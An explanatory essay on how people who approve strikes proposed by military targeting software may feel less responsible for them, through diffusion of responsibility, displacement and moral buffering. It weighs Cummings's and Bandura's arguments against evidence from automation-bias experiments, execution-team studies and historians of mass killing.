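# Diffusion of responsibility and moral buffering when people defer to targeting machines

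## What do diffusion of responsibility and moral buffering mean in a targeting process?

Armed forces increasingly use software to find and propose targets for people to approve. Diffusion of responsibility and moral buffering are psychological effects that may make those people feel less responsible for the resulting attack. Diffusion of responsibility occurs when people share a task and each feels less responsible because the others are there. In moral buffering, a machine's interface creates psychological distance between users and the harm they do through it. Both ideas predate today's targeting software, and it is still unclear how far either applies to people who approve attacks.

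Suppose a program that compares drone video, phone records and older intelligence marks a three-storey building as a probable command post. An analyst looks at the entry, finds nothing against it and passes it on. A military lawyer considers whether the law permits an attack, and a collateral-damage specialist estimates how many civilians the bomb would kill. The approver, meaning the officer with authority to order or release the attack, reads the file with both opinions and consents. After a crew fires, it emerges that a family lived in the building and that it was never a command post.

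The example is invented, and simpler than real targeting. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, list designating, identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving among the stages a target can pass through, with different people working at different levels of command. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense published military doctrine into a cycle of four phases: setting goals, identifying and listing targets, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. The bomb falls in the third phase, but the decision to drop it can originate in any of the first three. Developers make some of the choices even earlier, when they decide which types of target a system should look for. The question of who decided therefore has several correct answers, even before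 considering anyone's psychology.

"Who is responsible?" is also ambiguous because it can refer to three kinds of responsibility. *Felt responsibility* is how much a person sees an outcome as their own doing and theirs to answer for. *Ascribed responsibility* is how much other people hold that person accountable for it. *Legal responsibility* depends on whether a court could find that the person or state breached a duty, regardless of what anyone feels or thinks.

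The three can easily differ. The analyst may feel guilty for years about a strike that no inquiry ever asks her about, while the approver may feel untroubled even as newspapers print his name. Using a machine could also lead outsiders to blame the people involved either less or more. A project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The algorithm let them do it the algorithm helped them do it* (2022), set out to study whether AI deflects blame from the people who use it. The same researchers mention the opposite worry, which the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the *moral crumple zone*, where a human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. The most important legal duties in an attack come from international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, and Blanchard and Bruun treat it as an open question how far a user may rely on software to meet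 them.

### Diffusion, displacement and the moral buffer

*Diffusion of responsibility* is people's tendency to feel less responsible when they share a task or a duty to act with others. It is best known from experiments on bystanders to emergencies. In the example, the analyst knows that a lawyer will see the file. The lawyer assumes the analyst has established what the building is for, since that is the analyst's job. The approver sees two opinions and feels that competent people have already checked the case. Nobody has lied or refused a duty, but perhaps nobody has taken responsibility for determining whether the building is a command post.

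A related term, *social loafing*, means putting in less effort on a shared task than on the same task alone. Diffusion of responsibility is a feeling rather than a behaviour, so an analyst in a team can feel less responsible and still work as hard as they would alone.

*Displacement of responsibility* is treating a superior, a rule or a machine as the true author of one's own act. The crew displaces responsibility when it thinks of the strike as the approver's, the lawyer when she thinks that the rules permitted it and she only read them out, and the approver when he thinks that the system found the target. A person alone with a computer can displace responsibility but can't diffuse it, because diffusion needs other people. *Moral Disengagement*, an entry in the University of Texas's ethics glossary, Ethics Unwrapped, gives an example of each. A company displaces responsibility when it says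 silly regulations forced it to hide its violations, and a manager diffuses it when he says it wasn't his idea and everyone agreed.

Both are forms of what the psychologist Albert Bandura called *moral disengagement*, the ways people switch off self-condemnation while doing harm. *Selective Moral Disengagement* (Bandura, 2002) groups diffusion and displacement of responsibility together because each lets people minimise their own part in the harm.

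*Moral buffer* is a more recent term from engineering. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, uses it for the psychological distance an interface creates that lets users separate themselves ethically from what they do through it. She says it is related to, but distinct from, Bandura's moral disengagement, which happens within a person. The buffer is an extra layer between the person and the act, such as a screen, a procedure or an automated recommendation, and in her account disengagement can happen through it. The idea also applies outside weapons. One of her examples is APACHE, a hospital program that estimates when further treatment is futile. Staff who follow it could tell themselves that the computer had ended the life support.

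Research on groups had already indicated that people feel less responsible for a task when they share it. Cummings thinks that when a group works through a computer, the interface likely becomes one more member, so each person can offload responsibility onto both colleagues and the computer. If she is right, the software in a chain like the one above adds to diffusion as a sixth colleague would, and is also a convenient target for displacement. This is a conjecture, since her article reports no experiment of its own and argues from work on obedience, distance and cockpit automation. She writes of the buffer that "the possibility exists". She also says that the loss of moral responsibility among people who work together through computers was understood much less well than ordinary loafing, and she asks for more research on it.

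### What the software does

A *decision support system* is software that ranks, labels or recommends while a person formally decides. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish three functions, which one system may combine. The software can describe, for instance by filtering hours of video down to the minutes that show movement; predict, for instance where enemy troops will go next; and recommend, by nominating a target or proposing a course of action. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks a target without further human input, so it attacks a civilian it mistakes for a fighter. When a decision support system makes that mistake, harm follows only if a person accepts the output and acts on it.

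The line between supporting a human decision and making it can be thin. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage what the system has detected, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself. Nadibaidze and colleagues keep the term "support" because it is in common use, but they do not assume that the software strengthens the human role, since in some reported cases it seems to have diminished that role.

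A machine affects people's sense of responsibility most when it recommends targets. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that software for processing intelligence may take over much analytical work without necessarily replacing human judgement about whom to kill, whereas software that nominates targets lets people offload that judgement. They also think autonomous weapons are less prone to this problem, though more dangerous in other ways. An autonomous weapon proposes nothing to its user, so the user has no recommendation to shift responsibility onto.

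Three systems dominate the public reporting as of 2026.

- **Maven Smart System** (United States). Palantir's platform combines satellite, drone, radar and intelligence data and identifies possible targets. On the screen, yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, while a further tool proposes a weapon for each target, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026).
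- **Gospel**, or Habsora in Hebrew (Israel). It proposes buildings and other structures as targets, drawing on drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data.
- **Lavender** (Israel). It scores individual people on such things as phone records, social-media connections and frequent changes of address, and ranks them by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat. Wood and colleagues caution that public knowledge of it comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. The Israeli military calls it a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

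The list is probably incomplete. In March 2026, Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *How Does Israel Exploit Artificial Intelligence in the Aggression against Iran and Lebanon?*, relaying a report in the Israeli daily Haaretz, described a newer Israeli army infrastructure that also processes attack plans and targets.

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that one Pentagon official credited Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day, and that another put its users at more than 100,000. We can't tell from the strike figure how many of the targets the software nominated, or how long anyone looked at each, since many teams work in parallel. Tom's Hardware relays a claim that bears more directly on diffusion, that one American corps, with roughly 20 people, matched the targeting output of a cell that had needed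 2,000 in the earlier Iraq war. If that is even roughly right, the software reduces the number of people in the chain. Having fewer colleagues should leave less room for diffusion, but each remaining person depends more on the machine, which leaves more room for displacement, so we can't assume that the two effects grow together.

The makers and users of these systems insist that a person decides. Palantir's position is that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) recounts that the Israeli military said in June 2024 that analysts must investigate Gospel's suggestions independently and then obtain an authorised officer's approval. Officers who worked with Lavender, however, have described far less thorough checks. Critics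 see the approval as part of the problem. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, charges that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions. Even if that charge is only partly right, a signature on a file is good evidence of who formally decided, but poor evidence of what that person checked and no evidence of whether they felt the decision was theirs.

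### Why automation bias is a different thing

*Automation bias* is giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability justifies. Cummings describes a common form of it, in which people who have a computer's answer disregard contrary information or don't look for it.

The definition of automation bias depends on the machine's reliability, so agreeing with a machine is not in itself a bias. If nine in ten of a program's nominations are correct, a reviewer who knows nothing else about a building gives its nomination the proper weight by treating it as 90 per cent likely to be right. (Whether 90 per cent is enough to bomb a building is a separate question.) But a reviewer who dismisses clear video of children going in and out every morning, on the assumption that the program must have taken that into account, is showing automation bias.

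Whether a reviewer trusts the machine too much doesn't determine whether she feels responsible for the strike. She may have this bias and still feel fully responsible. She believed in the program and chose to rely on it, so when the names of the family come out, she regards their deaths as her doing. Another officer may study the video carefully, correctly conclude that the building is a weapons store and approve the strike, yet still feel that the machine made the decision and he only signed off on it.

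The two also call for different evidence. To find automation bias, an experimenter plants errors in the machine's output and counts how many people follow them. Cummings cites a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people monitored gauges while doing a second task with an automated aid. Of 40 participants, 39 made errors by following wrong directives, although contrary indications were present and could be verified. That is strong evidence of misplaced reliance in that setting, but it doesn't show whether people felt less responsible. In a study much closer to the subject, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave volunteers in a drone simulation a robot adviser whose feedback was random. The volunteers reversed their decisions about killing in 61.9 per cent of disagreements in one experiment and 66.7 per cent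 in another. This study also measured choices, confidence and opinions of the robot, not felt responsibility.

### Two claims to test

People who worry about targeting software often treat two separate claims as one. The first is that the machine makes approvers feel that the decision isn't theirs, and the second is that this feeling leads them to stop checking.

One claim is that the machine makes people feel less responsible. Cummings holds that automated aids can cause operators to relinquish their sense of responsibility because they perceive the automation as in charge. To test this, researchers have to compare people who make the same decision with and without a machine's recommendation, and measure how responsible each group feels for the outcome. Counting how often people agree with the machine doesn't measure how responsible they feel.

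The second claim is that people who feel less responsible check less well. The nearest support in Cummings is a second experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, from 2000, in which people who had to justify their performance in a simulated flight made fewer automation errors and did better overall. But the experiment varied what participants had to answer for to others, which may have changed how responsible they felt or only made them anxious to avoid embarrassment. Poor checking can also result from lack of time. Operators of a Patriot battery that shot down friendly aircraft during the Iraq war had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, and someone with ten seconds can feel entirely responsible and still check almost nothing. Causation could also run the other way, if people who contribute little to a decision reasonably feel less responsible for it. A proper test would have to vary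 felt responsibility while holding time, information and the machine's reliability fixed, and then count how many wrong recommendations people catch.

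## How could a screen make killing feel like someone else's decision?

Cummings, an engineer who had flown fighter jets for the US Navy, made an early version of her argument about the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators could redirect to a new target in mid-flight with a mouse click. In *Ethical and social issues in the design of weapon control computer interfaces* (2003), she feared that a "user-friendly" interface for such a weapon might make its controllers feel less responsible, so that they would decide faster and think less about the consequences. *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004) considered weapons that need a person only when their goal changes, and swarms, in which people are even further removed from each decision. Her 2006 paper gives the fullest version of the argument.

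### From distance to eroded accountability

Cummings doesn't number her steps, but the argument has five.

1. People kill more readily from a distance. Her main source is Dave Grossman, a military historian and psychologist, who ranks ways of killing by range, from hand-to-hand combat out to artillery and bombers, and holds that resistance to killing falls as the range grows. He reports virtually no refusals to fire from long range, but significant instances of refusal in hand-to-hand combat. She also cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which more people refused to give electric shocks when they could see the victim.
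2. A screen adds emotional distance. Grossman counts video screens and thermal sights as a psychological buffer and speaks of "Nintendo warfare". Cummings thinks that weapon controls resembling popular video games detach users further, because they make killing look like any other task on a computer.
3. Users may treat the computer as an agent, and then as a legitimate authority. Airline pilots ask of their flight computers, "Why did it do that?" People are prone to this when automation does a great deal and gives them little feedback. Trust can also build up through habit. If the hospital program APACHE keeps giving accurate advice, overworked staff may adopt the advice as a rule of thumb and eventually as the default.
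4. Users who think the machine is in charge feel less like moral agents. Automation can also confine them to one compartment of a large system, where they have little idea what their own actions are for.
5. Accountability erodes. Users blame the computer for errors, and commanders may redirect missiles in flight without the careful deliberation that went into older missiles, which took months of planning.

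Cummings expects the moral buffer to affect educated officers more than junior ranks. In older systems, a commander decided to fire and ordered a subordinate to press the button, so the subordinate could say he was following orders. The planners and pilots who control newer weapons have the authority to refuse a launch, which makes that excuse less available to them. They could instead say, "I was only following the recommendations of the automation."

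The fifth step is the weakest because "accountability" can mean either the responsibility an officer feels or the responsibility others assign to the officer. For the second kind to erode, the officer's superiors and the press would also have to believe that the computer decided, and the paper contains no evidence that they do. The opposite happens in a moral crumple zone, where people blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator had little control over.

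### The interfaces she faults

In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. Cummings faults the display that tracked the aircraft, which didn't show how fast its altitude was changing. Controllers had to compare readings taken at different times and calculate the change in their heads or on a scratch pad during combat. They concluded that the airliner was descending towards the ship when it was climbing away. She also cites the Patriot missile system, whose displays were confusing and often wrong and whose operators lacked training. Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people.

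Neither case is good evidence of a moral buffer. A controller who wrongly believes that an aircraft is diving at his ship may still feel fully responsible for shooting it down. Cummings grants that designers could treat both cases as usability failures and insists that the problem goes deeper, but the facts she gives are nearly all about usability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts a detail that is closer to her third step. Two other warships nearby had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but their captains didn't dispute the Vincennes's identification because they thought its sophisticated Aegis system gave its crew information they lacked. The captains deferred to a machine on another ship, but the anecdote doesn't show whether they felt any less responsible for what followed.

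Her third interface, an Excel-based program for planning missile strikes, fits the argument better. It helped an officer work out an "optimal" mission, with a cheerful cartoon dog offering help. The likely user was a well-educated, mid-career officer with authority to choose both the weapons and the targets. Cummings argues that such a graphic could detach planners from the deaths they were planning. She considers the objection that a friendly interface eases heavy stress, but answers that making the task more "fun" is the wrong way to do that. The dog may simply have come with Excel, since Microsoft's office software then had animated helpers. If so, people designing office software set the tone of a weapons interface. But nobody compared planners who had the dog with planners who didn't, so its effect is a guess.

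### Earlier work on blaming computers

For the fourth step, Cummings cites a later printing of a 1992 article on human agency and computer system design by the psychologist Peter Kahn and the computer scientist Batya Friedman. Cummings uses it to support the claim that people with a weakened sense of agency may consider themselves largely unaccountable for what they do with a computer. Weckert (2007) reprints the article in *Computer Ethics*, along with a 2001 essay by Donald Gotterbarn that lists "blaming the computer" among the excuses computing professionals make for failures. Such excuses are weak evidence that people feel unaccountable, though, because someone who blames the computer at an inquiry may not believe it.

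*It's the Computer's Fault* (Friedman and Millett, 1995) examined whether people who blame a computer mean it. The researchers interviewed 29 male computer science students about two invented cases. In one, a computer error gives a cancer patient too much radiation; in the other, a program rejects a qualified job applicant. Each case had a version with no human involved, one with a low-ranking operator, such as a hospital orderly, and one with a qualified person in charge, such as the attending physician.

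Seventy-nine per cent of the students thought that computers make decisions, 45 per cent thought that they have intentions, and 83 per cent thought that they do at least one of these. Only about 21 per cent, or six students, consistently blamed the computer for the error. This proportion didn't differ significantly between the versions, so putting a physician in charge did not noticeably reduce blame for the computer. Most of the justifications for blaming people (80 per cent) were that someone had fallen short of a reasonable standard, for instance through negligence. Almost all of those for blaming the computer (96 per cent) were about its part in the chain of events that led to the harm, so a student who "blamed" the computer may have meant little more than that it was one of the causes.

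Cummings cites these interviews as a sign that even experienced users hold computers at least partly responsible for errors. That is true of the six, but the interviews also cast doubt on her argument. Most of the students who saw the computer as some kind of agent did not consistently blame it, so believing that a machine makes decisions doesn't always lead people to blame it. The students were also judging accidents that happened to other people in a story, and nobody asked them how responsible they felt for anything they had done themselves.

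### Physical distance, abstraction and authorship

Cummings treats three possible buffers as one: physical distance between the user and the victim, abstraction (how little of the victim the screen shows), and apparent authorship (the user's impression that the machine made the choice).

Cummings's own examples show that these effects can occur separately. Missiles fired from over 1,000 miles away put physical distance between people. The cartoon dog doesn't change that distance, but it makes the task on the screen seem less like killing. With APACHE, a doctor can stand at the bedside, look at the patient's face and still think that the computer ended the life support, so the buffer comes only from attributing the decision to the computer. In *Unmanned Robotics & New Warfare*, Cummings (2010) later used "moral buffer" to mean only people's greater readiness to use deadly force at a distance.

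A screen makes killing feel like someone else's decision only if it changes who seems to have made the decision; emotional distance alone isn't enough. A bomber crew in the Second World War could feel very little for the people below and never doubt who had dropped the bombs. Milgram, whom Cummings quotes, described a bombardier who knows that his weapons will cause suffering and death, but whose knowledge is "divested of affect". He is numb to the deaths but hasn't displaced responsibility for them onto anyone else.

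The evidence Cummings takes from Grossman's figures on refusal and Milgram's shock experiments concerns people's willingness to harm someone far away or out of sight, not whom they regarded as the author of the act. The refusal figures are hard to interpret even as evidence about distance, because a gunner miles from the enemy is also safer and less afraid, and often works in a crew, watched by others. A machine that makes recommendations can also seem to be the author of the act, and Cummings's evidence for that effect consists of airline pilots' remarks, interviews with students and an imagined hospital ward.

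An experimenter could separate the three by giving volunteers the same simulated decision and changing one thing at a time.

| Possible buffer | What changes | What stays the same | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical distance | The user believes the target is nearby or on another continent | The picture, the facts and the source of the proposal | Users feel less responsible when the target is far away |
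| Abstraction | The screen shows people on video or a symbol on a map | The distance, the facts and the source of the proposal | Users feel less responsible when they see a symbol |
| Apparent authorship | The user picks the target or the software proposes it | The distance, the picture and the facts | Users feel less responsible when the software proposes |

The experiment would need another group, which gets its proposals from a human colleague. If the colleague's advice made volunteers feel less responsible by as much as the software's did, the effect would come from advice in general. The volunteers would also have to say how bad they feel about the people harmed and, separately, how far the outcome was their own doing, because distance might change only the first answer. Keeping the facts fixed would be hard because video carries information that a symbol lacks, so users who see it may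 catch more mistakes whether or not they feel more responsible.

Simulations are also limited because volunteers know that nobody will die, which makes every victim in a laboratory abstract. These experiments are therefore better for studying apparent authorship than for studying the other two.

Cummings ran no such experiment, and other researchers were slow to do similar work on the weapons most relevant to her concern. *Conscientious Centaurs*, an article in the *Journal of Advanced Military Studies*, still says there is little research on how autonomous weapons affect their users morally and psychologically.

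### Does a screen move the victim further away?

Artillery and bombers had long range before computers did, and both appear at the far end of Grossman's scale, so long range can't be what the computer adds. A screen may even reduce the effect of distance. A bombardier saw a city from several miles up, while a drone operator on another continent may watch one man for hours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who acts from thousands of miles away may not know those affected and may experience the consequences only in part, which can reduce the responsibility she feels. But the encyclopedia also notes that remote-controlled robots let their operators see round the next corner, which helps them think about what a decision will do.

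A detailed video feed thus makes killing less abstract without changing the physical distance. Some drone crews report distress after watching their targets die, which suggests that distance alone doesn't numb people. Those crews may still not feel that the decision was theirs, because a person can grieve over a death and attribute it to whoever gave the order. Some screens also show no video. An officer who approves a list of coordinates with a score beside each is as far from the targets as a drone crew but can't see them.

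Cummings wrote in 2010 that finding a suspected enemy, identifying him and authorising force against him had often taken days or weeks, and that drones and their networks had cut this to minutes or perhaps hours. She gives this loss of time for reflection, along with the moral buffer, as a reason to expect more killing. An observer could mistake one for the other, since a rushed officer may strike carelessly while feeling fully responsible.

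### Her advice to designers

Cummings advises designers to avoid anything that makes a weapons interface resemble a leisure game, especially where the interface demands a very quick decision. She also favours less automation in uncertain settings, even if users must do more work, because people who do some of the thinking stay engaged with the decision. A planner who has compared the options herself also has less reason to think that the machine chose. Friedman and Millett propose, more directly, that a system should make clear to its users that a human "who", and not a computer "what", is responsible for the consequences. A strike program might do this by showing the approver's name beside each target, though it is unclear whether the name would still affect how approvers feel after a hundred such screens.

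Cummings also recommends involving as few people as possible in the decision, to limit social loafing, although she expects accountability to come mostly from an organisation's structure and policies. In 2010 she saw promise in nearly the opposite arrangement, in which lawyers, politicians and military leaders could all watch the same video at once and agree on the right decision, which might make attacks safer and more ethical. A lone approver has nobody to catch her mistakes, but when a dozen people watch one feed, each may assume that someone better qualified is looking.

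## How do people in an organisation excuse themselves from harm they help to do?

A dozen people can watch one video feed and agree to a strike that kills a family, though none of them is cruel. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, Bandura (1999) tries to explain how people live with harm of this kind. He argues that as people grow up, they adopt standards of right and wrong and learn to punish themselves with guilt and self-contempt for falling short. This restrains them mostly in advance, because someone tempted to do something cruel can foresee what she would think of herself afterwards. But people can escape this restraint by interpreting a situation so that their standards never seem to apply.

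Bandura describes eight such mechanisms of moral disengagement. Three change how the act looks, two (displacement and diffusion of responsibility) make the person's own part in it seem smaller, one plays down the consequences, and two concern the victim. Most of the documented examples in the table come from *Disengaging morality from robotic war* (Bandura, 2017), which applies the theory to American drone strikes. An example counts as documented if people used the phrase, argument or procedure, even if nobody has shown that it eased anyone's conscience.

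| Mechanism | What the person thinks | Targeting example | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | The act serves a worthy purpose | The Obama administration defended drone strikes as self-defence against terrorist threats | Documented |
| Euphemistic labelling | The act has a harmless name | Drone personnel called a watchlist profile a "baseball card" and a successful strike a "touchdown" | Documented |
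| Advantageous comparison | The alternative would be worse | Kenneth Anderson, an advocate of drones, argued that they cost fewer lives and that not using them is immoral | Documented |
| Displacement of responsibility | A superior, a rule or a machine is the true author | An approver tells himself that the software chose the building | Illustration |
| Diffusion of responsibility | So many people took part that little of it is mine | Under American rules, government lawyers approved the legality of strikes and two agencies nominated the targets | Division of work documented, its effect on feelings not |
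| Disregarding or distorting consequences | Little harm came of it | Officials often counted bystanders killed by drones as enemies until someone proved otherwise | Documented |
| Dehumanisation | The victims are less than human | A strike cell refers to the men it is watching as vermin | Illustration |
| Attribution of blame | The victims or the circumstances brought it about | After a family dies, an officer blames the fighters who hid among them | Illustration |

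The categories overlap. For example, Bandura treats the counting of dead bystanders as a euphemism, although it also hides how many civilians died. He considers justification, euphemism and comparison together the most powerful of the eight, because someone who believes a killing is noble gains self-respect from it as well as avoiding guilt.

In discussing displacement of responsibility, Bandura separates a person's duty to superiors from accountability for the effects of her actions. He thinks the best functionaries take the duty very seriously but feel no responsibility for the harm. A collateral-damage specialist could work carefully on her estimate and feel ashamed of an arithmetic error, yet still not regard the deaths as her doing.

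### What a recommending machine could strengthen

Bandura's article on robotic war deals with remotely flown drones and autonomous weapons, so applying his theory to software that recommends targets goes beyond his evidence. Displacement of responsibility is the most obvious mechanism to apply, but it fits imperfectly. In his account, people do things they would normally reject when a legitimate authority accepts responsibility for the effects, and a computer can't accept responsibility. An approver who shifts a decision onto the software may really be relying on the institution behind it, assuming that the army wouldn't have adopted the system unless it worked. A separate question is whether people can enter Milgram's agentic state, in which they see themselves as instruments of another's will, when they are following a program.

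Bandura observes that authorities often avoid asking obvious questions so that they never find out what they would rather not know. A commander who doesn't ask how often the targeting software is wrong in a particular district can later say, truthfully, that nobody told him.

Software can also divide the work further. Bandura argues that once people settle into a narrow routine task, their attention shifts from whether the enterprise is right to how efficiently they are doing their part. He thinks intermediaries, who neither make the decision nor carry it out and face the victims, disengage morally most easily. A system that recommends targets could turn more of the staff into intermediaries. For example, one person might set the score above which the program lists someone, another might confirm the address, and a third might forward the file.

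Bandura cites a 1975 experiment by Diener and colleagues in which people behaved much more cruelly when aggressive acts had a sanitised name. Targeting software can supply bland names and numbers in bulk. A reviewer who reads "nomination 212, score 0.87" sees no reference to killing a man. But a score doesn't make the act sound pleasant, as a euphemism does, and the experiment tested words, so it can't show that numbers have the same effect.

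Being unable to see the harm may matter most in practice. Bandura cites a 1970 study by Tilker for the claim that even a strong sense of personal responsibility restrains people only weakly when they can't see the harm they inflict. If that holds for targeting, putting an approver's name beside each target won't restrain him much on its own. He may also need to see what the bomb did, and a program that presents the next nomination as soon as he has approved the last one gives him little chance to look.

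Ringquist and Thompson (2026), two instructors at a US Army staff school, describe a related danger they call moral deskilling. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, they argue from Aristotle that people acquire practical judgement by exercising it, so commanders and staff who repeatedly defer to a machine may lose it. This differs from Bandura's idea, since an officer could feel fully responsible for a decision he no longer knew how to make. Their argument is philosophical, and they decline to judge whether the Israeli officers who used such systems in Gaza suffered from moral deskilling.

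### Prison staff who carry out executions

The closest field study of killing divided into small tasks is Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo's *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (2005), which assessed staff at penitentiaries in three Southern US states on all eight mechanisms of moral disengagement. Michael Osofsky had done 246 interviews by the time he graduated from Stanford, according to La Nación's *Cómo se enfrentan tareas moralmente reprochables*. The researchers compared the teams that carry out executions with support teams, who comfort the families of the murder victims and the condemned prisoner, and with guards who have no part in executions.

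The execution teams made the most use of moral, social and economic justifications, and went furthest in disowning personal responsibility and dehumanising the prisoners. The support teams rejected moral disengagement, and so did the uninvolved guards, though less firmly. A person's role in the execution therefore seems to matter more than how close they are to it. The Death Penalty Information Center's *New Resource Stanford Psychologists Study Impact of Executions on Prison Staff* summarises the result as disengagement rising the closer staff are to the execution. This is too simple, because the support teams are closer to it than the uninvolved guards and yet rejected disengagement more strongly.

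Bandura's encyclopedia entry *Moral Disengagement in State Executions* describes how five officers strap a prisoner down, each taking one part of the body: the left leg, the right leg, the left arm and torso, the right arm and torso, or the head. They feel a strong technical responsibility for doing it properly. One guard said the sentence was a matter for judges and juries, and "It's not up to me to say yea or nay". Another, at San Quentin in California, maintained that he "wasn't the executioner", although he had strapped prisoners' legs to the chair at 126 executions.

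These remarks fit diffusion and displacement well, but we can't tell from the study whether dividing the task produced them. It had no comparison group that executed prisoners without dividing the work, and the three groups may have differed before they took up their roles. Psychiatric News' *Researcher Enters Minds Of Death-Row Officers* reports that Osofsky had earlier interviewed 50 death-row staff, most of whom worked there by choice. People who already think murderers deserve to die may be more willing to join an execution team.

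Bandura reports that support staff became more disengaged as they took part in more executions, which suggests that the work changes people. But he attributes this to their hearing victims' relatives describe how brutally the victims had died. Hearing this could harden anyone against the prisoner, and it has nothing to do with dividing up the task.

A guard at an execution who says that judges and juries decided is right. A court has already settled guilt and sentence, and nobody expects him to re-examine the evidence. An approver of strikes may tell himself that the software has settled what a building is for, but his job is to check. Believing that the decision was made elsewhere spares a guard some distress, but in an approver it could lead to a family being killed.

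Dividing the work doesn't protect everyone on the team either. ABA Journal's *Executioner was convinced he would be condemned to hell* describes a South Carolina newspaper's interviews with ten people involved in executions, in which the worst affected were those who gave the lethal injection or pressed the button for the electric chair. *It's Not Gonna Leave Any Scars*, an analysis of three earlier publications on execution teams, also concludes that the procedure only partly insulates officers from stress. Distress isn't the same as feeling responsible, but whoever performs the last step may find it hardest to see the death as someone else's doing.

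### Detached officials or committed killers?

Writers on mass killing had described divided and routine work long before the prison study. The philosopher Hannah Arendt reported on the 1961 trial of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) she portrayed a man who spoke in official clichés and didn't think about what he was doing, and she called this the banality of evil. She didn't accept it as an excuse, arguing that a court tries a person even if he claims to have been a cog.

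The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman argued in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989) that in organisations generally, a long chain of officials separates each person's work from its result, so that a clerk may never see what his paperwork brings about. Each official then judges himself by how well he performs his own step, and this technical responsibility replaces moral responsibility. The strap-down teams' pride in doing their jobs properly is a small-scale example.

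Herbert Kelman and V. Lee Hamilton, in *Crimes of Obedience* (1989), named three processes that weaken moral restraint. Authorisation makes people feel that they have no choice to make, routinisation breaks the action into steps that leave no occasion for moral questions, and dehumanisation removes the victims from moral concern. Their central case was the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American soldiers killed about 500 Vietnamese villagers. The soldiers could see whom they were killing, so distance can't explain what they did. Not everyone at the scene went along. Bandura describes how Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and the surviving villagers, ordered his gunner to fire on the Americans if they attacked, and had about a dozen people flown to safety. Thompson said that the sight of a terrified woman with a baby in her arms moved him to act.

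Historians have objected that many perpetrators of the Holocaust were not detached functionaries. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), Christopher Browning studied a battalion of German reserve policemen who shot Jews in Poland at close range. Before their first massacre, the commander offered to excuse anyone who didn't feel up to it, and only about a dozen of some 500 men accepted at once. Browning attributed much of this to conformity. Daniel Goldhagen studied the same battalion in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and attributed its killings to a deep hatred of Jews. The two disagreed about motive, but both described men who knew what they were doing and weren't shielded from it by paperwork.

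Desk workers could also be committed to what they were doing. Ian Kershaw described German officials as "working towards the Führer", devising radical measures they thought Hitler would want without waiting for orders. Bettina Stangneth's *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011) draws on conversations recorded in Argentina in the 1950s, in which Eichmann spoke proudly of his work and regretted that he hadn't finished it. He didn't present himself as someone who merely passed on orders until he was on trial for his life.

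This evidence undermines the picture of the mindless cog more than it undermines Bandura's theory. Bandura cites Goldhagen with approval and points out that functionaries who disowned all responsibility would work only when told to. He also thinks that hatred makes it easier to disengage. But the historians' evidence is still a problem for him, because a man who is proud of killing because he believes it is right has no self-condemnation to switch off. It is unclear what moral disengagement adds to saying that he held murderous beliefs.

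Approving targets in a war isn't genocide, and the comparison extends only to how the work is organised. But the objection still applies, because an officer who approves nominations quickly out of a wish to see the enemy dead doesn't need to shift responsibility to a machine, and a better interface won't slow him down.

### Cause or excuse?

Much of the evidence for Bandura's theory has the same weakness as excuses about computers, because people gave it after they had acted. Eichmann's changed account illustrates this weakness. Dahl and Waltzer (2018), in *Moral disengagement as psychological construct*, make this objection to Bandura's use of public statements by tobacco executives and gun-rights advocates, who may have felt torn about what they were doing but kept quiet about it.

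Researchers can also study excuses outside the courtroom with questionnaires, but these have problems of their own. Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996), in *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, introduced the standard questionnaire for young people, which has 32 statements, four for each mechanism. Those who agree with more of the statements tend to be more aggressive and feel less guilt. These are correlations, so the excuses may lead to the aggression, or aggressive teenagers may adopt excuses that suit their habits. One statement is that it is all right to fight to protect your friends. Dahl and Waltzer point out that someone may agree with it because he has weighed loyalty against harm and thinks loyalty should come first.

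Such questionnaires also probably can't isolate the mechanisms that matter most for targeting software. In *Disengaging from Evil*, a study that followed adolescents over time, the researchers had to drop 11 of the 32 items before a single score fitted their data. *A Multi-Functional View of Moral Disengagement* tested 11 new statements on 136 people who had learned the consequences of their actions. The answers formed only two clusters, one of which combined displacing or diffusing responsibility with blaming and devaluing the victim. A high score on that cluster wouldn't show whether an officer despised the people on the screen or thought the machine had made the decision.

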